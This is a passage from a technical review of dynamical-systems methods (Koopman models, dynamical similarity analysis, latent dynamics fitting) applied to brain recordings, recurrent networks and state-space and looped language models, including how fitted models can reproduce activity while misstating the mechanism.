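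Oscillations suit the method much better. Liu and colleagues give a two-variable system with a limit cycle of radius 1. For angle $\theta$ and radius $r$, the functions $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $r^{-2}-1$ evolve linearly everywhere except at the centre. The first two rotate at constant speed and the third decays to zero, so the model gives both the frequency and the amplitude. The linearisation around the fixed point of Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network gave only the frequency.

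### Chaos and the continuous spectrum

Chaos is a separate obstacle, and it arises even with one variable. For example, the map that doubles a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part is chaotic because small differences double at each step. Under this map, the function $\cos(2\pi x)$ becomes $\cos(4\pi x)$ after one step, then $\cos(8\pi x)$, and each new function is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

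Suppose the dictionary holds all such cosines up to frequency 1,000. The fitted model can forecast $\cos(2\pi x)$ nine steps ahead, where the frequency is 512. At the tenth step the frequency is 1,024, which is outside the dictionary, so the model predicts zero, the long-run average. Doubling the dictionary adds one more step. Yadav and colleagues found a similar logarithmic gain when they forecast single units of a chaotic network.

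The fitted matrix maps each function to one with twice the frequency, until the frequency exceeds the highest one included, much like the feedforward chain in the section on reservoirs. All its eigenvalues are zero, apart from the one for the constant function. Yet under the exact dynamics no function loses variance. A finite set of functions with that property could only oscillate forever, whereas these lose all correlation with their past. Mathematicians call this mixing, and the corresponding spectrum is continuous, meaning it has no separate frequencies. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) describes continuous spectra as typical of chaotic and turbulent flows, and notes that reducing the operator to a finite matrix destroys them.

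*The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) explains that a finite matrix can also have false eigenvalues or miss part of the true spectrum, even as the dictionary grows. Residual DMD, the method in the 2022 paper, measures how closely each candidate eigenvalue and its function satisfy the eigenvalue equation of the true infinite-dimensional operator, so that analysts can discard the false ones. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) reports proofs that some other shortcomings affect every algorithm.

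### Delays and learned coordinates

The most common repair is to use the past as extra variables. One measurement of a steady oscillation cannot predict its own next value, because the wave passes through the same height on its way up and down. With the previous value included, an exact linear rule exists for any sine wave of frequency $\omega$:

$$x(t+1) = 2\cos(\omega)\,x(t) - x(t-1).$$

For more complicated systems, a theorem by Floris Takens guarantees that, under suitable conditions, enough delayed values of a partial measurement determine the full state. Using delayed values removes the need for a dictionary of nonlinear functions, but the number of variables grows quickly. Ten measurements with 75 delays give about 750 variables.

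Delays also have a less obvious drawback. The rule above holds for a wave of any height, so it predicts that if a push doubles the height, the wave will stay that high forever. A network with a limit cycle would return to its old height. The rule fits the settled oscillation perfectly but wrongly predicts the response to a disturbance, because the settled data contain no disturbances.

The other solution is to train a neural network to find the coordinates. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) combined SINDy with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few variables and reconstructs the data from them. Given high-dimensional data that were nonlinear mixtures of the Lorenz variables, the method recovered the right pattern of terms and reconstructed a trajectory with an error below 1 per cent over the length of the training trajectories. But to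 know what the coordinates mean, one has to interpret the encoder, which is itself a neural network.

To handle continuous spectra, *KoopGen* (2026) uses a second network to vary the linear operator with the current state, so the model as a whole is no longer linear. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators* (2025) describes a related option, an extra network that learns the eigenvalues, but finds that it may do no better than a fixed matrix when experimental conditions do not change.

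### Comparing networks by their dynamics

The best-known use of these ideas on neural networks doesn't interpret the matrix at all. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, fits a linear model with delays to the activity of each of two networks. It then looks for the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings the two matrices closest together:

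$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\rVert.$$

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units, covering four types of recurrent unit, on the three-bit memory task. They reduced each network's activity to ten principal components and fitted models with 75 delays and rank 100. A standard comparison of trajectory shapes grouped the networks by unit type. Under DSA, the distances were close to zero and the groups disappeared, which agrees with earlier work showing that such networks all share the same arrangement of stable fixed points.

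The reverse test used three noisy models of decision-making: two competing stable points, a line attractor, and a single stable point. Ostrow and colleagues chose the inputs so that all three had the same average trajectories. DSA still distinguished the models almost perfectly, because the noise in single trials shows how each system responds to small disturbances. In another test, they varied how far a ring attractor was cut open into a line, and the DSA distance stayed low until the ring was nearly closed, then jumped. These results are good evidence that the fitted matrices contain information missing from the shape of the activity.

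Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that the DSA distance cannot settle whether two systems have the same dynamics, in the sense that a one-to-one relabelling of states turns one system into the other. Their example compares an endless record of fair coin tosses, which shifts by one toss at each step, with a similar record for a die with three equally likely sides. The exact Koopman operators of the two systems are identical up to a rotation, so a perfect version of DSA would rate the systems as equal. But the coin produces 1 bit of information per step and the die 1.58 bits, so no relabelling can match them. The operator's spectrum therefore does not determine how chaotic a system is.

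DSA can also report a difference between systems that are equivalent. Godara and colleagues took a simple contracting system and relabelled its states with a smooth curve. As the curve became more pronounced, the DSA distance between the original and its copy rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. DSA only tries to match the matrices by rotation, and a relabelling that stretches some regions of state space generally does not act on them as a rotation. Their alternative, which compares the matrices only through possible relabellings, gave distances below about 0.08. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the right one, and nobody would know that family for a real network.

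Inputs cause a further problem. The linear models in the memory experiment did not receive the input pulses, so they could not predict when a memory would switch. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA ignores how inputs affect the dynamics. Their version, *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026), separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its input, and they propose it for comparing brain circuits and artificial agents.

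DSA is also slow. One comparison took at least 30 seconds on a graphics processor, so comparing all pairs of 240 networks at that speed would take about ten days. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) describes a faster version. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies DSA to models trained on 12 cognitive tasks, but its recordings have only six time steps per trial, which is little data for a method that relies on delays.

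Researchers have also applied the Koopman operator to feedforward language models by treating depth as time. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) uses least squares to fit a single matrix to all the transitions between layers for prompts on a given topic. This matrix is the same for all those prompts and depths, whereas a layer's Jacobian is accurate near one state but changes with every input. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes Koopman modes as the units of explanation for such models and treats the output of attention, the operation that moves information between words, as an external input.

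### A predictor or an explanation?

A linear model with many fitted variables can meet one of the earlier conditions for a low-dimensional explanation, forecasting undisturbed activity, over a limited time. It often fails another, predicting the effect of a push, if the data contain only settled activity. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz compare such models with Kepler's ellipses, which describe the planets' paths but, unlike Newton's laws, not how a planet would respond to a disturbance. A third condition, accounting for the task, is the hardest to meet when the task is to hold one of several memories, because an exact linear model merges them.

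A matrix of rank 100 has 100 modes, each a function of hundreds of past values, so knowing its eigenvalues is far from knowing what the network does. The matrix is useful for prediction and, in DSA, for comparing dynamics. It becomes an explanation when a few of its modes have meanings that an experimenter can test, such as the angle of an oscillation or which side of a boundary the state is on. One could then push the network across the supposed boundary and check whether the memory changes.

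Sparse equations come closer to an explanation, since seven terms are few enough to reason about. The fluid example shows that they can also describe states away from the attractor if the data include them. They can reproduce chaos, which a finite linear model cannot do indefinitely, but they are limited by the number of variables they can handle. A large random network above $g = 1$ poses both problems, because its activity is chaotic and its attractor can have hundreds of dimensions.

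## Fitted models that match the activity but misstate the mechanism

A model can reproduce a circuit's recorded activity almost perfectly and still get the mechanism wrong. Sussillo and Barak could analyse their trained networks directly because they knew every weight. Neuroscientists do not have the weights of a living circuit, so they usually record some of its neurons, fit a model to the activity and analyse the model instead. If the model has a line attractor, they take this as evidence that the circuit has one too.

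### From a recording to a claim about mechanism

A latent dynamics model has a few hidden variables $x$ and two rules:

$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad y_t = f(x_t) + \text{noise}.$$

The function $g$ moves the hidden variables one step forward under the input $u$, and $f$ turns them into the recorded activity $y$. In a linear dynamical system, $g$ is a matrix. A switching linear system switches between several matrices. LFADS, a widely used deep-learning method, uses a recurrent network for $g$. A second network infers each trial's starting state and any unknown inputs from the recording. The low-rank networks that Valente and colleagues fitted also belong to this family. After fitting the model, the analyst looks for fixed points and slow directions in $g$.

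Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, applied this approach to a brain region involved in aggression. They defined a line attractor score,

$$\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2),$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants of the fitted model. They interpreted scores above 1, where the slowest direction lasts more than twice as long as the next, as a sign of an approximate line attractor.

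The argument from such a fit to a mechanism has three steps:

1. The model reproduces the recorded activity, including on trials held back from the fit.
2. The model therefore has the same dynamics as the circuit, with the same slow directions and attractors.
3. The circuit therefore works as the model does. For a line attractor, this means that its neurons hold a value by exciting one another just enough to cancel the leak.

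A good fit does not guarantee the right dynamics, because different rules can produce the same activity under the conditions of one experiment. Even if the model correctly identifies a slow direction, the slowness may come from input to the circuit rather than from the circuit's connections.

### A chain that looks like a line attractor

*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument on two simulated circuits that integrate an input, or keep a running total of it. One was a line attractor with symmetric connections and one eigenvalue of its weight matrix tuned to 1, which cancels the leak along one direction. The other was a feedforward chain, which retains the input by passing activity from one pattern to the next and whose weight matrix has only zero eigenvalues. Every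 pattern in the chain also connected to the last one, which kept the activity approximately low-dimensional, as latent dynamics models assume.

Linear dynamical systems with five hidden variables were fitted to recordings of 5 per cent of the neurons in each of two circuits, a line attractor and a chain. Both fits matched the recorded activity very well. Both also had a single slow direction and a line attractor score above 6, meaning that the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next longest. The fit correctly identified the line attractor, although it underestimated its time constant, but it wrongly indicated a line attractor in the chain, which has none.

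The error follows from the small number of variables. If each hidden variable decays at the same rate as a real neuron, a chain of five can hold a memory for only about five neuronal time constants. A longer memory requires a direction of activity that sustains itself. A direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays with time constant $\tau/(1-\lambda)$, where $\tau$ is the time constant of a single neuron, so an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a memory of 100 neuronal time constants. A small model of a long chain therefore needs an eigenvalue close to 1, which analysts read as a line attractor.

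Analysts often make this worse by choosing the smallest number of hidden variables that explains enough of the variance, which for these two circuits would be at most two. Models fitted with delays, as in the Koopman methods of the previous section, apparently could not distinguish the two integrators either.

### The effect of unrecorded neurons

Qian and colleagues also studied a case that they could solve exactly. A linear network receives independent noise of equal strength at every neuron, and the analyst fits a smaller network with one unit for each recorded neuron. For a very long recording, their formula for the fitted weights can be written as

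$$\hat A = B_{oo} + B_{oh}\,S_{ho}\,S_{oo}^{-1},$$

where $B$ holds the true weights, $S$ holds the covariances of the activity, and the subscripts $o$ and $h$ stand for observed and hidden neurons. The first term is the true wiring among the recorded neurons. The second is the influence of the hidden neurons, with their activity replaced by the best linear guess from the recorded neurons. The fit therefore attributes the hidden input to connections among the neurons it does include.

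If only one neuron is recorded, the formula reduces to

$$\hat A = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2s},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise and $s$ the variance of the neuron's activity. An isolated neuron has a variance of $\sigma^2/2$, so the fit correctly finds no self-connection. The last unit in a chain of 100 has a variance of about $5.6\,\sigma^2$, because noise has accumulated along the chain. The fit gives it a self-connection of 0.91 and a time constant 11 times too long. For a chain of 10,000 units, the self-connection would be 0.99. Neuroscientists call a connection from a neuron to itself an autapse, and Qian and colleagues call this one a "spurious autapse". They proved that if the number of recorded neurons at the end of the chain stays fixed while the chain grows, the largest fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach zero, as in a line attractor.

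Hidden neurons can also create false connections between different neurons in a fitted model. Suppose two recorded neurons are not connected, but both receive input from the same hidden neuron with weight 2. The formula gives a weight of 0.4 in each direction between them and a self-connection of 0.4 for each. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* describes a related problem in models that estimate how neurons respond to stimuli and to one another. The estimates are systematically wrong when unrecorded activity is correlated over time, and the errors are worse in strongly coupled networks.

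Not every network causes this error. If the eigenvectors of the true weight matrix are orthogonal, as in the symmetric line attractor, no fitted eigenvalue can have a larger real part than the largest true one, so the fit cannot produce a slower time scale than the network has. A chain's eigenvectors are not orthogonal, because each direction of activity feeds the next without feedback. Low-rank networks can also have non-orthogonal eigenvectors. Qian and colleagues simulated networks of rank 2 and 3 in which all eigenvalues were zero and noise along some directions strongly drove activity along others. Fits to 5 per cent of the neurons produced a line attractor at rank 2 and a plane attractor at rank 3, although neither network had such an attractor.

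In linear networks, the fitted eigenvalues stay below 1 because activity would otherwise grow without bound. In networks of tanh units, saturation limits the activity, so the fitted eigenvalues can exceed 1. This sometimes happened in simulations of low-rank tanh networks, making the silent state unstable and giving the model stable fixed points or limit cycles that the true network lacked. Four common fitting methods, including FORCE and backpropagation through time, produced false limit cycles when Qian and colleagues recorded 5 or 10 per cent of the neurons. Adding units to the fitted networks to represent the unrecorded neurons did not remove the problem.

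Models without hidden variables can still make these errors. The exactly solvable models of Qian and colleagues had one unit per recorded neuron but had false attractors. In *Trial matching*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2023) built a network of 1,500 spiking neurons, each matched to one neuron recorded in one of 28 sessions in mice. Their network isn't restricted to a handful of variables, but it leaves out most neurons in the circuit.

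### Correct states with incorrect dynamics

Fitted models can acquire false dynamics from a narrow range of training data as well as from missing neurons. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) trained a reservoir of 75 units on ten trajectories of the Duffing system, a standard nonlinear model that here has two stable fixed points. All ten trajectories led to the same fixed point. The reservoir could predict trajectories that led to the other fixed point, but only if the training trajectories started far enough from the fixed points. When the training trajectories started closer, some predictions converged to an attractor that the Duffing system does not have. A similar false attractor appeared even when the reservoir received the system's full state, so the narrow range of the training data was enough to cause it.

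Hidden variables can also have nearly correct values while the model has the wrong rule for how they change. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell produces electrical impulses. The equations have three hidden variables, the gates $n$, $m$ and $h$, which control the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Each gate relaxes towards a value set by the membrane voltage $V$. For the fastest,

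$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau_m(V)}.$$

Zang and colleagues trained models on simulated currents and voltages, but not on the gates. After training, they fitted a decoder to estimate the gates from the model's hidden variables and the voltage. They also used the decoder to calculate how fast the gates change in the model, and compared this rate with the one given by the true equations.

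When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the decoded $m$ matched the true one with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but the $R^2$ for its rate of change was only 0.11 to 0.30. Voltage alone predicted $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.976, which explains much of the high score for $m$. The gap also arises because the equation for $m$ multiplies any error in $m$ by $1/\tau_m$ when computing the rate. If $m$ is off by 0.02, the rate is off by 0.004 per millisecond when the time constant is 5 milliseconds, but by 0.1 per millisecond when it is 0.2 milliseconds. The model's own errors add to this or partly cancel it, so two models with equally accurate gate values can have very different dynamics.

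Zang and colleagues checked whether the test was too strict for any decoder to pass by applying it to known, reversible transformations of the true variables, which scored 0.995 and 0.970. Excessive strictness therefore doesn't explain the low scores, though the result applies only to the models and decoders they tried.

### Input or recurrence?

Even if the model finds real slow activity, the circuit may not sustain it and may merely follow a slow input, as in the earlier example. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model to recordings from motor cortex and found almost the same error over a wide range of connection strengths. The range ran from a network with no recurrent connections, in which the input produced all the dynamics, to one with strong connections between neurons that prefer similar directions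 of movement.

This problem is clearest in methods that infer the input from the recording. For example, a model can reproduce the activity of a one-bit version of the three-bit memory network without having any memory, if it infers an input that stays high or low until the next pulse. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* calls this "dynamical misattribution", and the recorded activity alone is not enough to detect it.

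In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) simulated a zebrafish larva that responds to moving patterns, using a known circuit of 36 units. When they ran the true circuit without its sensory input, it predicted the activity worse than a naive forecast that the activity would stay at its recent average. The input sustained the activity in the simulated fish, and without it the circuit's activity decayed to rest. An analyst comparing models without knowing about the input would have rejected the correct one.

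With the input included, the true circuit predicted the activity essentially perfectly, but a search for models still found a wrong one. Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of candidate models and tracked which predicted best. On familiar visual patterns, the winning model's errors were nearly ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods, but it did much worse on a new pattern. In the real circuit, one group of neurons responds to motion because an earlier group excites or inhibits it. The winning model made little use of the earlier group and gave the later one recurrent connections that do not exist.

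### Stimulating the circuit

Experimenters can test whether a circuit sustains its own activity by stimulating it directly. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) did this for the line attractor in the hypothalamus in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They fitted a switching linear system to neural activity in mice watching other mice fight, which gave a slow direction and a fast one. After removing the other mice, they used light to activate the five neurons that contributed most to the slow direction, in two-second pulses separated by 20 seconds.

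Each pulse raised the activity along the slow direction. The activity then declined slowly without returning to its starting level, so successive pulses added up, though the increase levelled off after the third. When Vinograd and colleagues activated five neurons from the fast direction, the activity soon returned to roughly where it had been before the pulse. If they had first pushed the activity along the slow direction, it returned to the new position. Stimulating neurons that belonged to neither direction had neither effect.

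This is good evidence that the activity doesn't merely follow a slow sensory input, since there were no fighting mice to supply one. It is weaker evidence against a feedforward chain within the hypothalamus, because a chain also adds up pulses until they reach its end. Holding activity for 20 seconds would take about 200 stages with time constants of 100 milliseconds each, which seems like a lot. But Vinograd and colleagues' network models matched their data best with slow neurotransmission, and slower signals would allow a shorter chain.

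Stimulating different neurons could tell the two mechanisms apart. In a line attractor, the component of a perturbation along the line lasts equally long whichever neurons are stimulated. In a chain of 100 units, the response to a pulse lasts about 100 time constants if the pulse goes to the first unit, but only about 10 if it goes to the 90th. Qian and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how precisely an experimenter would have to target the neurons to see such a difference. They also cite earlier experiments in monkey motor cortex by O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, in which low-rank models captured the activity's fast recovery after stimulation, while models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict it. Perturbations can therefore distinguish between models that fit the undisturbed activity equally well.

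### Using the wiring diagram

A connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, mainly helps fitted models avoid false connections. Lueckmann and colleagues repeated their search using information about how the circuit was organised and which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best model now recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. Compared with the earlier best model, its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller, its error in the response to a sudden disturbance was more than five times smaller, and it predicted the responses to the new visual pattern much better.

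This success came under favourable conditions, because the wiring information ruled out the very recurrent connections that the first model had wrongly included, and every unit in the circuit was recorded. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a wiring diagram corrects for hidden neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* reviews evidence on wiring constraints and partial recordings. Networks built on the connectome of the fruit fly's visual system, such as those in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), predicted neural responses in dozens of experiments. In theory, however, the same wiring diagram often allows many different dynamics, and recordings from a small subset of neurons can narrow these down.

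A connectome also cannot establish whether a circuit performs a computation or receives its result from elsewhere. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation* makes this point about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Recurrent and feedforward models of grid cells can have similar connections among the cells, so the connectome may not reveal whether the cells compute the animal's position or receive it from elsewhere. Perturbing the circuit might distinguish the two possibilities.

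### Fitting models to the interventions

Researchers can include stimulation in the data they fit, rather than using it only to check a finished model. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, assume that stimulation briefly replaces the natural evolution of some hidden variables and leaves the others alone. They explain that a fitted model can be wrong because several models fit the data equally well, which interventions can remedy, or because the true dynamics lie outside the class of models considered, which requires a more flexible class.

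Linear and nonlinear models were tested on three simulated decision-making circuits, with one stable point, a line attractor and two stable points. With data that included interventions, linear models recovered the first two circuits but merged the two stable points of the third into one. Nonlinear models recovered all three. In the circuit with two stable points, increasing the number of stimulations from zero to about 600 raised the accuracy of the recovered hidden variables from near chance to nearly perfect. Stimulations of varied strength worked much better than identical ones. Without enough stimulation, the models could still reconstruct the recorded activity almost perfectly. The accuracy of forecasts made from the starting state alone was a far better guide than reconstruction to whether the hidden variables were right.

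Tolle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a model recovers the true hidden variables except for their order, scale and zero point. One condition is that the recorded activity, apart from noise, determines all the hidden variables. A recording of 50 neurons from a chain of 100 stages does not meet this condition, because 50 smoothly varying numbers cannot determine 100 independent ones. Interventions can therefore help choose among models with the right variables, but the proof does not cover a circuit in which some variables leave no trace in the recording.

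The method also improved predictions for real brains. In one patient with epilepsy, the nonlinear model's forecasts of the response to stimulation at a site left out of training had a correlation of 0.71 with the recordings, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. The new site was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest training site, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict responses at distant sites. Better forecasts support the model's dynamics but don't confirm them, because nobody knows the true hidden variables of the patient's brain.

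### Testing the methods on known circuits

Simulated circuits let researchers check a fitting method against a known mechanism. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* trains networks on five tasks, simulates recordings from them and measures how well a fitted model recovers the firing rates, hidden variables and inputs. It also checks whether the model has hidden activity that the true network lacks, because such activity can improve the fit even on held-out data. Ranking models by fit alone can therefore favour the wrong one.

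Some methods do well on such tests. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted low-rank networks to simulated activity from the task in which a network stores a direction and then reports it. The fits recovered the approximate ring of fixed points that Driscoll and colleagues had found. In a separate test with sinusoidal inputs, the eigenvalues of the low-rank fits followed the input frequency, but those of networks with unrestricted weights did not. Other fits fail. The student thesis *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* reports models that matched the activity but not the time scales of the original networks.

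Testing a method on simulated circuits whose mechanisms are known can expose any of the errors described here, but only if those circuits include the mechanism that causes the error. A method tested only on networks with attractors might still find one in a feedforward chain. Researchers can add their own circuits to the toolkit, so before claiming a line attractor in a brain region, they could run the same analysis on a simulated chain with the same fraction of neurons recorded.

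## Dynamical analysis of large recurrent and state-space language models

An analyst of an open language model has every weight and can record every activation, so unrecorded neurons cannot distort the results as they can in studies of the brain. The analysis is still difficult because the model is large and its input changes with every word.

Language models can be recurrent in three senses. A state-space model such as Mamba reads a text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. Gated linear recurrences do the same with a slightly different update. Looped models apply one block of layers repeatedly to the same text before they answer. Any language model that generates text is also recurrent in that each new token becomes part of the next input. One can also treat a model's layers as time steps, but *Large Language Models as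 Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that models have only between 6 and about 100 layers, so long-run concepts such as attractors need finite-time versions.

Fixed-point analysis has explained small language networks. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan, David Sussillo and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative had learned an approximate line attractor. Positive and negative words pushed the network's state in opposite directions along the line, and the state's position recorded the sentiment of the review up to that point.

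### A different system for every text

A Mamba layer has many channels, and each channel $d$ keeps a small state vector $h_d$. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, write the update for token $l$, which arrives as a vector $x_l$, as

$$h_d(l) = e^{-a_d\Delta_d(x_l)}\,h_d(l-1) + \Delta_d(x_l)\,(S_B x_l)\,x_{l,d}, \qquad y_d(l) = (S_C x_l)^\top h_d(l),$$

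with the step size $\Delta_d(x) = \ln(1 + e^{s_d\cdot x})$. The numbers $a_d > 0$, $s_d$, $S_B$ and $S_C$ stay the same after training. The step size, the input weights $S_Bx_l$ and the readout weights $S_Cx_l$ all depend on the current token.

If $a_d = 1$, a token with a step size of 0.01 leaves 99 per cent of the old state, and fifty such tokens in a row leave 61 per cent. A single token with a step size of 3 leaves only 5 per cent. The layer can therefore retain most of its state through filler words and clear it when the subject changes. Each text produces its own sequence of decay factors and so defines its own time-varying system.

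A fixed point is defined for a constant update rule, but here the rule depends on the current token. Repeating the same token forever holds the rule constant. The decay factor always lies between 0 and 1, so the first layer then settles at a single state, and the layers above it settle in turn. Like an echo state network without feedback, the model has one fixed point for each constant input, but these points explain little about how it processes a sentence. Tokens with tiny step sizes leave almost any state nearly unchanged, so almost every state is a slow point until a token with a larger step size arrives.

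The same structure rules out chaos while the model reads a given text. Each layer's state depends linearly on its own past, and no layer feeds back into the layers below it, so the Lyapunov exponents per token are the values of $-a_d$ times the average step size, which are all negative. A disturbance can still grow temporarily as it passes from lower layers to higher ones, much as in a feedforward chain.

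The useful linearisation for such a system follows the text. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, score the influence of token $k$ in a text of $L$ tokens as

$$\lVert C_kB_k\rVert + \sum_{j=k+1}^{L}\lVert C_j\,A_{j-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\,B_k\rVert,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the decay, input and readout matrices at each token. This resembles the linear response of a reservoir, added up over all later outputs. They applied it to three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion that had different training data. The last third of the layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as the first third. On factual prompts the average scores were 112 for the small model and 193 and 271 for the two large ones, so training data mattered as well as size.

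The score has several weaknesses. It treats the matrices as given, although a different token would have produced different matrices. It covers each layer separately, and it uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel in the model add up in the score. A layer with larger internal numbers can also score higher without retaining more information. The abstract reports a bias towards recent tokens, but in the results the prompt had more influence than the generated tokens in all three models. The formula makes this outcome more likely, because an early token has more later outputs to influence. The score describes how strongly and how long a token can affect a layer's state, but does not explain what the layer computes.

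### Attraction across layers

Nguyen and colleagues study "attraction" across layers, not convergence of the state $h$ as the model reads. They treat depth as continuous time and the tokens as points on a sphere, because normalisation fixes each token's length. Their main theorem assumes that all layers have the same weights, that all channels share the same $a$ and $s$, that $S_C^\top S_B$ is symmetric, and that the first token $x_1$ satisfies $x_1^\top S_C^\top S_B x_1 > 0$. Under these assumptions, for almost all starting positions, every token converges exponentially to the direction of the first token or its exact opposite as depth goes to infinity.

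The case of two tokens with $S_C^\top S_B$ equal to the identity shows why. The first token stays still, and the angle $\theta$ between the two obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -c\,\sin\theta\cos\theta,$$

where $c$ is positive. A second token that starts less than 90 degrees from the first turns towards it, and one that starts further away turns to the opposite side.

The first token is an attractor in the strict sense, up to sign, but only in this idealised model. A real model that reached the limit would be useless, since every token would have the same direction, up to sign. Real models have a finite number of layers with different weights. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that concentration on the first token grows with depth and dominates the later layers. The theory gives a plausible reason for this concentration but does not explain how the model predicts the next word.

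### Looped models and the meaning of saddles

Looped models suit fixed-point analysis better because the input text or puzzle stays the same while the loop runs, so every round applies the same update rule. The state consists of the activations at all positions in the text.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for 128 rounds on mathematics problems. Three settled quickly, while Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, kept drifting. When a block of several layers settles, each layer has its own resting state, and the activity passes through the same cycle of states in every round. These resting states are fixed points in the ordinary sense, located numerically by taking the state after 128 rounds as the reference.

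The main design choice behind this stability is to feed the original input back in at every round. In models that do not rescale their activations between layers, one can write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e + \text{nonlinear terms},$$

where $e$ is the input. Without the repeated input, $A$ is the identity, so the linear part never forgets. With it, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ had a magnitude between 0.45 and 0.52 in three trained models, which roughly halves the slowest linear part of a disturbance in each round. Blayney and colleagues also found that each round tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary model's full depth, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction. Their results describe when the model does what, but they don't explain how it reaches a particular answer.

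Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*. They studied small looped models that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual riddles. For each puzzle, they varied only the starting state, along a random two-dimensional slice of the state space, and counted the rounds until the decoded answer stopped changing. This number varied smoothly across the slice on easy puzzles but formed intricate patterns on hard ones, where neighbouring starting states could take very different numbers of rounds to reach the same answer.

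They attribute the delays to saddles. Slow trajectories lingered in certain regions before reaching the solution, and the states there decoded into answers that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ended in a dead end. Neighbouring trajectories also separated most on puzzles where the model changed its answer often. Saddles in the three-bit memory network marked the boundaries between stored memories, whereas here they correspond to mistakes the model can still correct.

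The strongest evidence comes from a small looped transformer that Lai and colleagues trained to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3, which gives 6,561 candidate answers. Early in training, most of the stable fixed points were wrong answers, and each trajectory went smoothly to a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers had become saddles, and the trajectories began to travel past them to the right answer. Only the unknowns that need several steps of elimination, rather than direct substitution, had positive finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which are growth rates of small perturbations measured over a limited number of rounds.

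This links a dynamical quantity to a specific part of the computation, though it doesn't identify the algorithm that does the elimination. A further test would be to push a state off a saddle in each unstable direction and check whether the decoded answer changes as predicted.

Lai and colleagues use "transient chaos" in its technical sense, for trajectories that separate for a while and then converge. This differs from the chaos of a random network above $g = 1$, because nearby trajectories here end at the same stable point. They use "basin" more loosely. The word usually means the set of starting states that lead to one attractor, but most of their maps show how long different starting states take to reach a single solution. Their statistics exclude slices in which fewer than 90 per cent of the starting states reached the final solution, so they apply to puzzles that the model solves reliably.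 Some of the patterns are true fractals, while others become simpler at finer resolution. Clark cites this work as suggesting that looped reasoning becomes transiently chaotic on harder tasks, and names the Lyapunov spectra of looped transformers as a target for future theory.

### Fixed points that move

When a network's update rule changes over time, an analyst can freeze the rule at each moment, find the fixed point of the frozen system, and track how that point moves. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) does this for the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that updates itself for a set number of internal steps, or ticks, on one fixed input. The version studied is an image classifier, not a language model. It has 4,096 neurons, runs for 50 ticks, and keeps a memory of how pairs of neurons have been active together.

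With the memory frozen, the state converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. At a typical fixed point, the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.15, and all 3,456 restarts from other states converged to the same fixed points. In the running network, the memory changes at every tick, so the fixed point moves and the state follows one tick behind. The state's average distance was 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

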